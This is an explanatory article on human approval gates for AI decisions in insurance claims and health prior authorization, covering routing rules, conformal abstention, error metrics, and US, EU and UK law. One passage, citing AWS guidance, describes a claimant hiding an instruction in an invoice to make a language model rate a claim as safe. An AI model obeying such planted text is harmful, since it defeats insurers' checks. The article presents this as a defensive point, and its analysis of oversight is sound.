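# Human approval before AI claims decisions take effect: speed, errors and reviewer workload

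## What an approval gate is and what its speed is compared with

An approval gate is a step at which a person approves, changes or rejects an AI recommendation before it takes effect. Insurers use these gates for payments and refusals, clinics for treatment advice, and banks for loans and fraud alerts. The gates are meant to keep the software's mistakes from reaching patients or customers, but they slow decisions because someone has to get to each case, read it and decide.

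An approval gate can speed decisions up or slow them down, depending on what it is compared with. An insurer whose staff used to do everything by hand may well decide sooner once software prepares the file, even though a person still signs off. But the same process is slower than letting the software pay the claim unaided. People who argue about keeping "a human in the loop" often have different alternatives in mind, in which case both sides can be right.

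### How a claim reaches payment or refusal

A claim is a request that an insurer pay for a loss or a service under a policy. It begins when the policyholder or a third party notifies the insurer of what happened. The insurer then assigns an adjuster, who investigates the claim and works out what the insurer owes. In Tokio Marine HCC's *Claims process*, an insurer's outline of its own workflow, the adjuster determines whether the policy applies before turning to liability and damages.

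The insurer can refuse a claim early, at the coverage check. *Loss or Claim Adjustment*, an online primer, lists the usual grounds for refusal: the loss never occurred, the policy excluded it or had lapsed, the loss fell outside the agreement, or the policyholder broke a condition. At some point the insurer also checks for fraud, mostly by asking whether the loss happened as the claimant described it. The insurer then values the loss, and software already helps with this step. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence*, from the association of US state insurance regulators, describes tools that estimate repair costs from photos and past data. Finally, the insurer pays or refuses. A decision that refuses, reduces or ends a payment, a treatment or a service is called an adverse decision.

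Consumers expect claims to be settled within five days, according to a trade article mentioned in Big I's *The Claims Handling Process for Agents*, an adjuster's account of the job.

In prior authorization, a health insurer decides before a treatment whether to cover it. When a claim is made after treatment, the insurer decides whether to pay and how much. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the US health policy research organisation KFF, also describes concurrent review, in which the insurer decides during treatment whether to continue covering it. Insurers often call any of these decisions "utilization review" when they involve medical necessity.

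A slow prior authorization can delay treatment, while a slow decision after treatment delays payment. The work also differs, because much of the sorting of claims after treatment doesn't need a doctor. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers such claims on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual health plans. Medical necessity made up only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for denying in-network claims. A quarter of the reasons were administrative, such as duplicates and missing information, and 36% were classed as "other".

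### One claim under four arrangements

The claim and times in this example are invented. A hose behind a washing machine splits while the owner is away, and the water ruins the floor. The owner claims $4,800. The policy covers sudden leaks but not slow seepage and has a $1,000 deductible, so the insurer should pay $3,800.

When a claim is handled entirely by hand, an adjuster pulls up the policy, the photos, the plumber's invoice, the contractor's estimate and the record of earlier claims. In an interview for *Claims AI's safest first win* (Green, 2026), the consultant Rob Galbraith describes adjusters gathering information from eight to twelve sources and consolidating it into one. If this takes 75 minutes and the decision another 15, the 90 minutes of work might be spread over six days because the adjuster has other files open.

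With an approval gate, AI prepares the file and a person approves it. The software collects the same documents, checks the photos for signs of old rot and recommends paying $3,800. The recommendation sits in a queue for two days before the adjuster spends 15 minutes reviewing it, agrees, and the money goes out. The gate is the two-day wait plus the 15-minute review. The adjuster also made a decision in the manual arrangement, so the AI has replaced the manual collecting but not the human judgment.

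In another arrangement, the AI acts at once and a person checks a sample afterwards. The software pays the owner the same day, and a month later an auditor checks one in twenty paid claims. PwC's *Forensics Today* suggests something like this for lower-risk claims, with a human second reviewer for riskier or exceptional ones. Sampling can show the insurer how often the software errs, but if the software missed the seepage in this claim, the insurer has only a one-in-twenty chance of noticing, and only after paying.

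Under full automation, which the industry calls straight-through processing, a case goes from arrival to payment with no human step. A person reads the file only if the owner complains.

| Arrangement | Adjuster's work before the decision | Time to payment | When a person can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | 90 minutes | 6 days | Before payment |
| AI prepares, a person approves | 15 minutes | 2 days | Before payment |
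| AI acts, a person checks a sample | None | Same day | Afterwards, in 1 claim of 20 |
| Full automation | None | Same day | Only after a complaint |

These times apply only when the documents arrive with the claim. If the plumber takes three weeks to send the invoice, all four arrangements take at least three weeks.

Insurers mix the arrangements. In *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026) reviewed surveys that the regulators' association ran between 2021 and 2025, and concluded that in claims and fraud detection AI more often supports human decisions than replaces them. Nearly half of the car insurers surveyed already used it to give adjusters information. Some insurers use or plan to use AI to select claims with a low fraud risk for a fast track. An insurer can therefore have an approval gate for some claims and not others, and it needs a routing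 rule to decide which claims need approval.

More recent testimony supports this, though the evidence is limited. In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told state regulators that "a human is in the loop" was the most consistent answer insurers gave him about governance, according to the minutes (NAIC, 2026). He had heard this mostly in conversation and had seen little documentation. He also said that systems that act by themselves were still mostly in early pilots.

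The fullest overview for health insurers is *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a Stanford policy brief by Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026). It cites a survey of large health insurers in which 37% reported using AI for prior authorization, 44% for deciding claims and 56% for utilization management broadly. The tools often check whether a patient meets the insurer's criteria, then generate a recommendation and the accompanying letters. In Cole and colleagues' tabulation of the survey, the brief's headline figure of 84% of insurers using AI for something also includes insurers that were only planning or exploring its use.

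Galbraith thinks AI can safely collect the evidence, serving as an evidence workbench while the adjuster decides the claim. Mello and colleagues are less comfortable with this. When software assembles the evidence and writes the summary, they argue, it may give the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer. An adjuster might notice the photo of old rot while going through twelve sources but miss it when reading a summary. Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses complex ones without an AI-curated summary, even though this saves less time. If they are right, the 75 minutes in the example included some checking as well as clerical work.

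### Faster or slower than what

A gated system is faster than fully manual work if the AI saves more time on the file than the reviewer's checking and the wait in the queue add. This has to be measured, and either system may turn out to be faster. If the reviewer distrusts the AI's summary and reopens every source, the summary saves no time.

Each decision takes effect later with an approval gate than under full automation, because a person must first review the software's answer. The gate can save time only afterwards, by stopping errors that would otherwise lead to complaints and appeals.

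Neither comparison fits a programme that adds review where little or none existed. Traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, has long required prior authorization for few services. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports about 2 requests per 100 people in traditional Medicare in 2024, compared with 1.7 requests per person in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers run the plans. In January 2026 the government launched WISeR, a pilot in six states that requires prior authorization for additional services and tests the use of AI to conduct it. Patients who need those services would otherwise be treated without waiting for approval, so even a very quick gate is a delay. Some of the effort is not extra, however, since KFF notes that prior authorization in traditional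 Medicare keeps the same documentation requirements and only applies them earlier.

### What the person at the gate can change

Two approval gates can look alike on a flow chart but give the reviewer very different powers. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify human involvement using the oracle machine, an idea from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that runs by itself but at certain points queries an outside source, here a person, and continues with the answer. They call this a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and merely stopping the machine doesn't count.

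Under what they call trivial monitoring, the machine makes no real queries, and the person can let it proceed or halt it. Under endpoint action, the machine makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output. Involved interaction means more than one real query, and the number may not be limited in advance. In their example, a route planner can offer a driver one route to accept or reject (trivial monitoring), offer several to choose from (endpoint action), or work through the trip with the driver from the first decision about where and when to go (involved interaction).

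These categories make some older terms more precise. A human "out of the loop" cannot intervene. A human "on the loop" supervises and steps in when necessary, and trivial monitoring is the form of this in which the human can only stop the machine. A human is more "in the loop" the more real queries the machine sends them.

On the washing-machine claim, an adjuster who can only approve or stop the software's decision is a trivial monitor. One who can change $3,800 to $3,100 takes an endpoint action. It would be involved interaction if the software prompted the adjuster partway through to say whether a stain looked old, then recalculated, and the adjuster could still change the final sum. Claims fit this scheme a little awkwardly. A driver who rejects a route can drive without one, but when an adjuster stops a decision, the owner of the ruined floor still needs an answer. Someone then has to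 work the file by hand, which gives a busy reviewer a reason to approve the software's decision.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because each real query reveals something about what the machine is doing. They concede that the more often person and machine hand the work back and forth, the harder it becomes to say who caused a bad outcome. Involved interaction can also be slower, since every extra question can add another wait.

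They also sort failures by origin: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, or outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. They argue that trivial monitoring is especially prone to fatigue and to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Endpoint action depends entirely on one moment, so an incomplete summary or too little time can make it fail. Their main case is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its system first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. At an approval gate the machine waits, so no reviewer faces a deadline like that, though a long enough queue can still reduce the time available for each case.

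Mello and colleagues call a gate that fails in this way a "toothless human-in-the-loop". Many health plans must by law have a medical professional review every denial, but the brief reports growing concern that these reviews are not thorough enough. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026), a summary of the research behind the brief, adds that reviewers may lack the time, expertise and incentives to do the job well. How often reviews fall short is unknown, because no public data show whether AI makes insurers' decisions better or worse.

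### Measuring speed and workload

Review time is the time a reviewer spends working on one case. Cycle time is the total time from a case's arrival to its decision or payment, including waiting. If cases spend most of that time in a queue, an insurer can halve its review time and leave its cycle time almost unchanged.

A short review time may mean that the software prepared the file well, or that nobody read it. The American Medical Association cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, in a review process that used AI. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denied claim, or roughly 100 hours in total.

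Reports usually give cycle times as medians, which can hide long waits when software decides most requests and people decide the rest. If software approves 70 of 100 requests instantly and the other 30 wait ten days for a person, the median is zero and the mean is three days, and neither figure shows the ten-day wait. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found median response times of about one day for standard requests in 2025, when federal rules allowed 14 or 15 days. Insurers don't have to report how often they exceeded the limit. The response times also exclude appeals, so a request that an insurer denies within a day and approves weeks later counts as a one-day decision.

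Throughput is the number of cases decided in a given period. It rises when reviewers work faster, when easier cases arrive, or when the same case comes back. KFF explains that in the HealthCare.gov data, a denied claim still counts as denied if the provider files a new claim instead of resubmitting the original, even if the insurer pays the new one. One hospital bill then appears as two decisions. Utilization here means the share of reviewers' available time that arriving cases take up, and it largely determines how long cases wait. It is unrelated to "utilization review".

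### Measuring errors

The override rate, the share of AI recommendations that reviewers change, is easy to count but hard to interpret. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the reviewer corrects 50 of them and changes nothing else. The override rate is 5%. If better software makes only 20 wrong recommendations in 1,000, and the reviewer corrects all 20 but also changes 30 correct ones to wrong ones, the rate is still 5%. In the first case 50 errors remain, and in the second 30 remain, all introduced by the reviewer.

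Telling these apart takes two further measures. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, 50% in the first case and 100% in the second. The false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers change to wrong ones, here zero and about 3%. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, and if every correction is itself right, then:

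- override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*
- errors that remain = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

An insurer can calculate the override rate from its own logs. For the other measures, it needs an independent check to establish the right answer in each case.

A very low override rate is ambiguous as well. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026), a software vendor's account of the August meeting, remarks that if every review ends in approval, the review may be little more than a click. But excellent software would also produce that record. Imsirovic's own test, in the NAIC minutes, was that a company should be able to show a case in which a person challenged the result, changed it or stopped the process. That test is easy to pass, but a gate at which no reviewer has ever intervened would fail it.

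Reversal on appeal is the share of appealed denials that the insurer or an outside reviewer later overturns. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, according to KFF, insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. Appeals therefore overturned about 9% of all denials at least partly. About 3.6 million denials went unappealed, and their error rate is unknown. It is probably below 80%, assuming people tend to appeal when they expect to win.

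A successful appeal doesn't prove that the first reviewer made a mistake. According to KFF, it may mean that the insurer should have approved the request at the start, or that the request lacked documents that arrived later. In the second case, the refusal may have been correct given the documents the reviewer had.

A low appeal rate doesn't necessarily mean few errors. On HealthCare.gov, consumers appealed fewer than 1% of denied in-network claims in 2024, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Appeals also rarely reveal overpayments, because hardly anyone contests them.

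## Which cases must wait for a person

An insurer that uses human approval for AI claims decisions has to choose which claims wait for a reviewer. It could hold all of them, only the refusals, only the expensive ones, only those the software is unsure about, or a few at random. Each rule gives reviewers a different amount of work and lets different mistakes through. For some health insurance decisions, the law already sets the rule.

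### Five rules on the same thousand claims

Suppose software makes recommendations on 1,000 home insurance claims and gets 70 wrong. The insurer would pay too much on 45 of these and wrongly refuse or reduce payment on the other 25. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| Routing rule | Claims a person reviews | Wrong recommendations among them | Wrong recommendations that pass unseen |
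|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 1,000 | 70 | 0 |
| Adverse decisions only | 150 | 25 | 45 |
| Claims above $10,000 | 100 | 10 | 60 |
| Claims where the software is unsure | 150 | 40 | 30 |
| A random one in ten | 100 | about 7 | about 63 |

A reviewer may miss a wrong recommendation, and may miss more of them when there is more to review. This is the usual argument against reviewing everything. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. The guidance, written for companies whose software agents act by themselves, instead recommends letting the agent read data freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and requiring stricter approval for financial transactions and deletions. AWS gives no data for the warning, though it's plausible.

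An adverse-only gate lets the software approve claims on its own but requires a person to review every adverse decision. In the example, reviewers see all 25 wrong refusals but none of the 45 overpayments. The workload can be small. According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 8% of requests in 2024, so a gate on denials alone would have sent roughly that share to reviewers if software had recommended denial as often as insurers finally denied. Because only refusals take up a professional's time, the gate also gives the insurer a mild reason to approve doubtful requests.

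The insurer has to define "adverse" carefully. Paying $3,100 on the washing-machine claim instead of $3,800 is an adverse decision even though the owner gets a cheque. If the software keeps requesting documents, it hasn't refused the claim, but the owner still has no money.

A dollar limit sends the largest claims to a person but lets small mistakes through, and these can add up when the software repeats them. If it undervalues floors by $300 on 500 claims, customers lose $150,000 even though no single claim comes near the limit. Applying the limit to the amount claimed is better than applying it to the amount recommended, because an error that lowers the recommendation can also let the claim skip review. The owner of the ruined floor claimed $4,800 and the software recommended $3,800, so a $4,000 limit would send that claim to a person only if the insurer tested the amount claimed.

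Reviewing a random sample of claims is useful mainly for measuring how often the software errs across all claims. Reviewers who see only refusals or only large claims learn little about its error rate elsewhere. A sample of 100 still gives only a rough estimate, since 7 errors would be consistent with a true error rate of about 3% to 14%.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that people outside the sample get no protection. This is worse if the software does badly on a small group and the sample includes few cases from it. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, and higher sampling rates where risk is high or confidence is low. An insurer could also hold sampled claims until someone has checked them, instead of checking after payment,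 but some customers would then wait longer purely by chance.

Insurers can combine these rules, for instance by holding for review every refusal, every claim above $10,000 and 2% of the rest. AWS advises against letting a language model alone decide which requests are risky if it reads the same untrusted material the request is based on. A claimant could hide an instruction in an invoice that leads the model to rate the claim as safe. AWS recommends using fixed rules to decide which requests go to a person, with the model's risk rating as an optional input.

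AWS also describes standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later cases that match it go through without further review. This leaves reviewers with fewer cases, but they approve the matching ones before seeing them, so AWS wants each approval to be narrow and revocable.

AWS suggests that if nobody responds in time, the system should pass the case to someone else or fall back on a safe default, typically blocking the action. Blocking makes sense for a suspicious bank transfer, but in prior authorization it leaves the patient without treatment, so it isn't obviously the safe choice.

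### Routing by confidence

To route claims by confidence, the software scores each recommendation, usually by estimating the probability that it is right. The insurer sets a threshold, and recommendations that score at or above it take effect at once. Below the threshold, the software abstains from deciding, and the claim joins the queue for a person.

Here are the same 1,000 claims, sorted by score:

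| Score | Claims | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or above | 600 | 6 |
| 0.85 to just under 0.95 | 250 | 24 |
| 0.70 to just under 0.85 | 100 | 20 |
| Below 0.70 | 50 | 20 |

With the threshold at 0.70, reviewers get 5% of the claims and 50 errors pass. At 0.85 they get 15% and 30 errors pass. At 0.95 they get 40% and 6 errors pass.

Each time the threshold rises, reviewers see fewer errors per additional review. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.85 adds 100 reviews and brings 20 more errors to a reviewer, or one error for every 5 reviews. Raising it again to 0.95 takes about 10 reviews per error, and reviewing the remaining 600 claims would take 100 per error. At $15 a review, it would cost $1,500 to put each of those last errors in front of a reviewer, and $3,000 to correct each one if reviewers catch half. Whether that's worth it depends on what a wrong decision costs and who bears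 that cost.

This assumes that a low score means a likely error. A score is well calibrated if, among claims scored 0.90, about 90% of the recommendations are right. Even with well-calibrated scores, some confident mistakes get through, and they tend to be the ones nobody anticipated. For example, if none of the photos of the washing machine show the old rot, the software may give a wrong recommendation a high score.

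The EDPS warns against assuming that software will pass unusual cases to people. A system may register high uncertainty and still proceed because nobody built a mechanism to stop it. The EDPS suggests that software for welfare claims should alert a person when, for example, income records conflict with what the applicant declared. That trigger doesn't depend on the software's own score. An insurer could similarly hold any claim for review if the plumber's invoice predates the leak.

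The threshold also has to match reviewers' capacity. Fraud teams, for example, often have to route alerts according to how many their analysts can handle.

### Conformal abstention

Unlike a threshold of 0.85, a cutoff chosen by conformal prediction comes with a guarantee about how many errors will pass. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested the method as a rule for deciding which cases go to a person.

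The method needs a set of past cases with known answers that the model did not train on. For each one, take how implausible the model found the true answer:

- implausibility of an answer = 1 − the model's estimated probability of that answer

The next step is to find the cutoff that about 90% of those past cases fall at or below. For a new case, the software keeps every possible answer whose implausibility is no higher than the cutoff. If it keeps exactly one answer, it acts on that answer. If it keeps both or neither, a person decides. As long as new cases resemble the old ones, the answers it keeps will include the right one at least 90% of the time.

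That 90% is an average over all cases, so a method can reach it while failing on a rare kind. If 20 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, a method that is right about 900 honest claims and no fraudulent ones still reaches 90%. Mondrian conformal prediction fixes this by computing a separate cutoff for each answer, so that the 90% guarantee applies to fraudulent and honest claims separately.

Suppose the single cutoff is 0.30, set almost entirely by honest claims, and a new claim has an estimated 25% chance of being fraudulent. "Honest" has an implausibility of 0.25, below the cutoff, so it remains a possible answer. "Fraudulent" has an implausibility of 0.75 and is ruled out, so the software pays the claim. If fraud has its own cutoff of 0.80, because the model usually assigns real frauds a low probability of fraud, both answers remain possible and the claim goes to a person. A claim with a 5%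 chance of fraud is still paid automatically, because the implausibility of "fraudulent" is 0.95, above even the higher cutoff.

Singh and colleagues tested this on 15 public datasets with 7 kinds of model and 3 ways of adjusting the probabilities, repeating each combination with 10 random seeds, for a total of 3,150 runs. The datasets cover 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, 284,807 card transactions of which 0.17% were fraudulent, and 101,766 US hospital admissions, as well as truck failures, oil spills and diseased trees. None of them covers insurance claims.

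With one cutoff for everything, the surviving answers included the right one in 30.5% of the rare cases on average. Separate cutoffs raised that to 92.2%. The contrast was largest in the truck data, where under some models a single cutoff covered 0.8% of component failures and separate cutoffs covered 89.8%. This part of the result is convincing, and the mathematics gives reason to expect it.

The drawback is a heavier review workload. A single cutoff sent 12.5% of cases to a person, separate cutoffs sent 38.3%, and a further version that also accounts for costs sent 71.9%. An insurer that automates to review fewer claims might not want a rule that sends seven in ten to a person.

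The savings are harder to assess. Singh and colleagues counted a false alarm as costing 1 and a missed rare case as costing 10, then varied the cost of a review. At a review cost of 0.5, they report an average cost per case of 0.313 for the cost-aware version, against 0.510 for an ordinary threshold tuned to the same costs. But their summary of results lists 0.021 for the cost-aware version and 0.340 for the tuned threshold. With 71.9% of cases under review, a cost of 0.021 is possible only if reviews are almost free. At 0.5 each, the reviews alone would cost about 0.36 per case, more than the tuned threshold's total of 0.340. On the summary's figures, the extra review lowers the total cost only if one review costs less than about half a false alarm.

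No human reviewers took part, and the main calculations assume the person is always right. In a variant with human error, the savings lasted as long as reviewers erred in fewer than 18% of cases. Singh and colleagues hold that error rate constant but acknowledge that a heavy workload could tire reviewers and raise it. They also warn that the guarantee weakens when conditions change, and that the cutoff for rare cases becomes unreliable with fewer than about 50 past examples. Both problems would arise with a new kind of insurance fraud.

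Conformal routing can also conflict with an adverse-only gate. When the method rules out every answer except "fraudulent", it lets the software act without review, which could mean refusing the claim. Even with a 90% guarantee for honest claims, the method can rule out the right answer for as many as 98 of the 980 honest claimants in the example. An insurer that wants a person to approve every refusal therefore has to add a separate rule.

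### What US law requires of health insurers

The US laws that dictate which cases a person must decide mostly concern health insurance, and mostly decisions about medical necessity. California was among the first states to act. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care based wholly or partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances.

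The law applies to review before, during and after treatment. It also covers the companies that insurers hire to do the reviewing, as the California Department of Insurance confirms in its guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025).

In practice, the law seems to require a licensed professional only for denials and changes, although the wording leaves some doubt. If approving a request counts as determining medical necessity, a professional would have to make approvals too. But another part of the same section lets a health plan's ordinary staff approve requests and reserves denials and changes for licensed professionals, so the narrower reading seems more likely. The section defines artificial intelligence but not "delay", and software that puts a request in a queue for a doctor has arguably delayed it. The law firm Reed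 Smith (2024) called the law both prescriptive and vague.

California's SB 1120 doesn't cover denials made because a claim is a duplicate, a form is missing or the policy has lapsed. Few in-network denials on HealthCare.gov are based on medical necessity, so a rule of this kind wouldn't require a person to review most denied claims there. The law also doesn't cover car or home insurance.

Seven states passed such laws in 2026, joining California, Texas, Arizona, Nebraska, Connecticut and Maryland, according to *AI health insurance laws* (2026) from RISE, an association for health plan staff. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes four of the seven in detail, and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) covers Alabama's.

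| State | In force from | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | June 11, 2026 | Only a licensed professional may deny a prior authorization on medical necessity, and the insurer may not rely solely on AI |
| Iowa | July 1, 2026 | AI may do the initial review of a prior authorization but may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading it |
| Alabama | October 1, 2026 | AI alone may not make the coverage decision |
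| Georgia | January 1, 2027 | A person must conduct a review, with a clinical peer taking part, before AI issues an adverse determination |
| Utah | January 1, 2027 | Whoever denies a preauthorization on clinical grounds must use independent medical judgment |

Colorado's law also starts in January 2027, and Illinois's in January 2028.

These laws differ in how much they require of the reviewer. A ban on AI as the sole basis for a denial is easy to comply with, since a reviewer who reads the AI's summary and agrees has arguably supplied a second basis. Utah's standard is stricter because the reviewer may not rely solely on a recommendation from another person or a machine.

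Some laws also cover more than prior authorization. Arizona's law covers claim denials as well, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Indiana bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for downcoding a claim (paying for a cheaper service than the one billed) on medical necessity, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. Downcoding is easy to overlook as an adverse decision because the provider still receives some money.

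A few states are requiring insurers to report their use of AI in denials. Washington's insurers will have to report the share of prior authorization denials in which AI assisted. Maryland's insurers must report quarterly whether they used AI in adverse decisions, according to the American Medical Association. Such reports could show how often AI contributes to denials, but not how many of those denials were wrong.

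Many US employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves instead of buying insurance. Becker's *Federal vs. state AI rules* explains that a federal law, ERISA, usually shields these plans from state insurance rules, so state law does not cover a large group of patients. ERISA does require a "full and fair" review of claims. For Medicare Advantage, Reed Smith describes federal guidance from February 2024 that allows AI to assist as long as human professionals take part in decisions on medical necessity. Medicare's WISeR pilot has its own rule on clinicians' role in denials.

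The state laws may not last. KFF Health News's *Deadly Denials* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that seeks to preempt most state regulation of AI, and KFF describes later White House recommendations that Congress do the same by statute. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, argues in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* that an executive order can't override state laws in this way, which would mean the laws stand until Congress acts.

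Separate rules limit how long a request may wait. Since January 2026, a rule from the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency has given Medicare Advantage and Medicaid plans seven calendar days to decide a standard prior authorization request and 72 hours to decide an urgent one. As issued, the rule did not cover prescription drugs, and its time limits did not apply to HealthCare.gov plans.

SB 1120, as passed in 2024, gives California plans five business days to decide a request, or 72 hours when the patient faces an imminent and serious threat. Plans have 30 days for reviews after treatment. These periods start only once the plan has the information it reasonably needs and has asked for. The deadlines apply whether or not a person reviews the request, so they matter most for requests that must wait for a person.

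Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* (October 2026) describes a separate rule for clinics, Assembly Bill 1979, which takes effect in January 2027. The law will require health facilities and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps so that a licensed provider keeps independent professional judgment when AI informs care.

### What European and British law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right isn't limited to health or insurance. Refusing someone a loan could qualify, and refusing an insurance claim for a ruined floor perhaps could too, but a trivial adjustment to a claim probably wouldn't.

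A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and contest the result. An insurer can therefore lawfully use straight-through processing for some claims, provided a customer who objects can reach someone with the power to change the decision.

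Human approval takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer actually makes the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. An insurer whose reviewers nearly always accept the software's recommendation might face a similar argument.

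Britain rewrote its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act keeps tight restrictions on significant automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. It generally permits other significant decisions to be automated with safeguards, including the chance to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British health insurer therefore has more reason than a British home insurer to keep human approval before decisions take effect.

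*Human review*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reports that the Act's data protection provisions are now in force. It also states that a proper review requires reviewers with the knowledge, authority and independence to challenge the software, and a caseload small enough to give each decision appropriate time. The organisation should log every override and the reasons for it.

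Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will also require high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

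For insurance, the Act's list covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, which happen when someone buys a policy. It doesn't include claims handling or any decisions in car or home insurance. The list also includes judging a person's creditworthiness, but not detecting financial fraud. It includes public bodies' use of AI to decide who is eligible for benefits or healthcare, so a public health programme may fall under Article 14 even though a private insurer deciding a claim does not.

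### Whether reviewers can do what the laws assume

All these rules rely on a person noticing when the software is wrong, but Ben Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people mostly can't. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. The documents concern government, but Green notes that much of the analysis also applies to private organisations.

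Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to avoid, because a token reviewer is enough to satisfy the letter of the law. But Green thinks that giving reviewers real discretion often fails too. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often reject the advice of risk-scoring software, typically to detain people it recommended releasing. Explanations don't reliably help either, since some studies found that they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

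Green also argues that oversight rules do harm, even though they look like a precaution. A legislature that would never let flawed software decide alone may accept it if a person has to approve its decisions. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame. After police in Detroit arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the vendors blamed the investigators, although others had chosen the system.

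Green wants agencies to have to justify using an algorithm at all, test whether people can oversee it before they adopt it, and win public approval, rather than remove the people and let the software run. Green would let the software do most of the work where a decision needs little discretion and the software has proved trustworthy, and would exclude it where the decision needs discretion and the software is untrustworthy.

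One reply to Green is that a reviewer makes someone accountable. SB 1120 requires a denial sent to a doctor to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so the doctor can call that person to dispute it. This is better than an anonymous letter, but it doesn't fully answer Green, who would point out that the letter names the reviewer and not the executive who bought the software or set the caseload. The EDPS shares this worry and wants investigations to cover the system's design as well as the operator's conduct.

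Another reply is that people can challenge decisions afterward. Denial letters in California must give the clinical reasons and explain how to file a grievance, and European law gives people ways to challenge automated decisions. But Green observes that people can then seek help only after they have been harmed, and that many lack the means or knowledge to do so. The low appeal rates in US health insurance are consistent with this.

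Part of the objection also doesn't apply if people review only proposed refusals. The judges Green discusses did damage by turning lenient recommendations into harsh ones. A reviewer who sees only proposed refusals can leave a wrong one in place or wrongly approve a claim, but can't refuse a claim that the software would have paid. Apart from the wait, then, even a careless reviewer leaves the claimant no worse off than full automation would. Green's point about legitimacy still applies, however. If an insurer uses harsher software because a doctor signs the denials, and the doctor rarely disagrees, patients may well lose more than they gain.

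The EDPS accepts much of Green's criticism but attributes the problems to reviewers' working conditions. Drawing on research by Sterz and colleagues, it says effective oversight requires an operator to have a means of intervening, enough information to evaluate the decision, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS paper isn't a legal interpretation, so an insurer could meet none of these requirements without necessarily breaking any of the laws above.

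Its examples show how organisations can undermine those conditions. Advisers in Polish job centres were formally allowed to override software that sorted unemployed people into categories, but they had heavy workloads, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients, targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy, and many staff processed them without proper review. The EDPS also cites an EU study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more inclined to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's and tended to put their company's interests first. A doctor employed by a health insurer could face the same pressure to favour the company.

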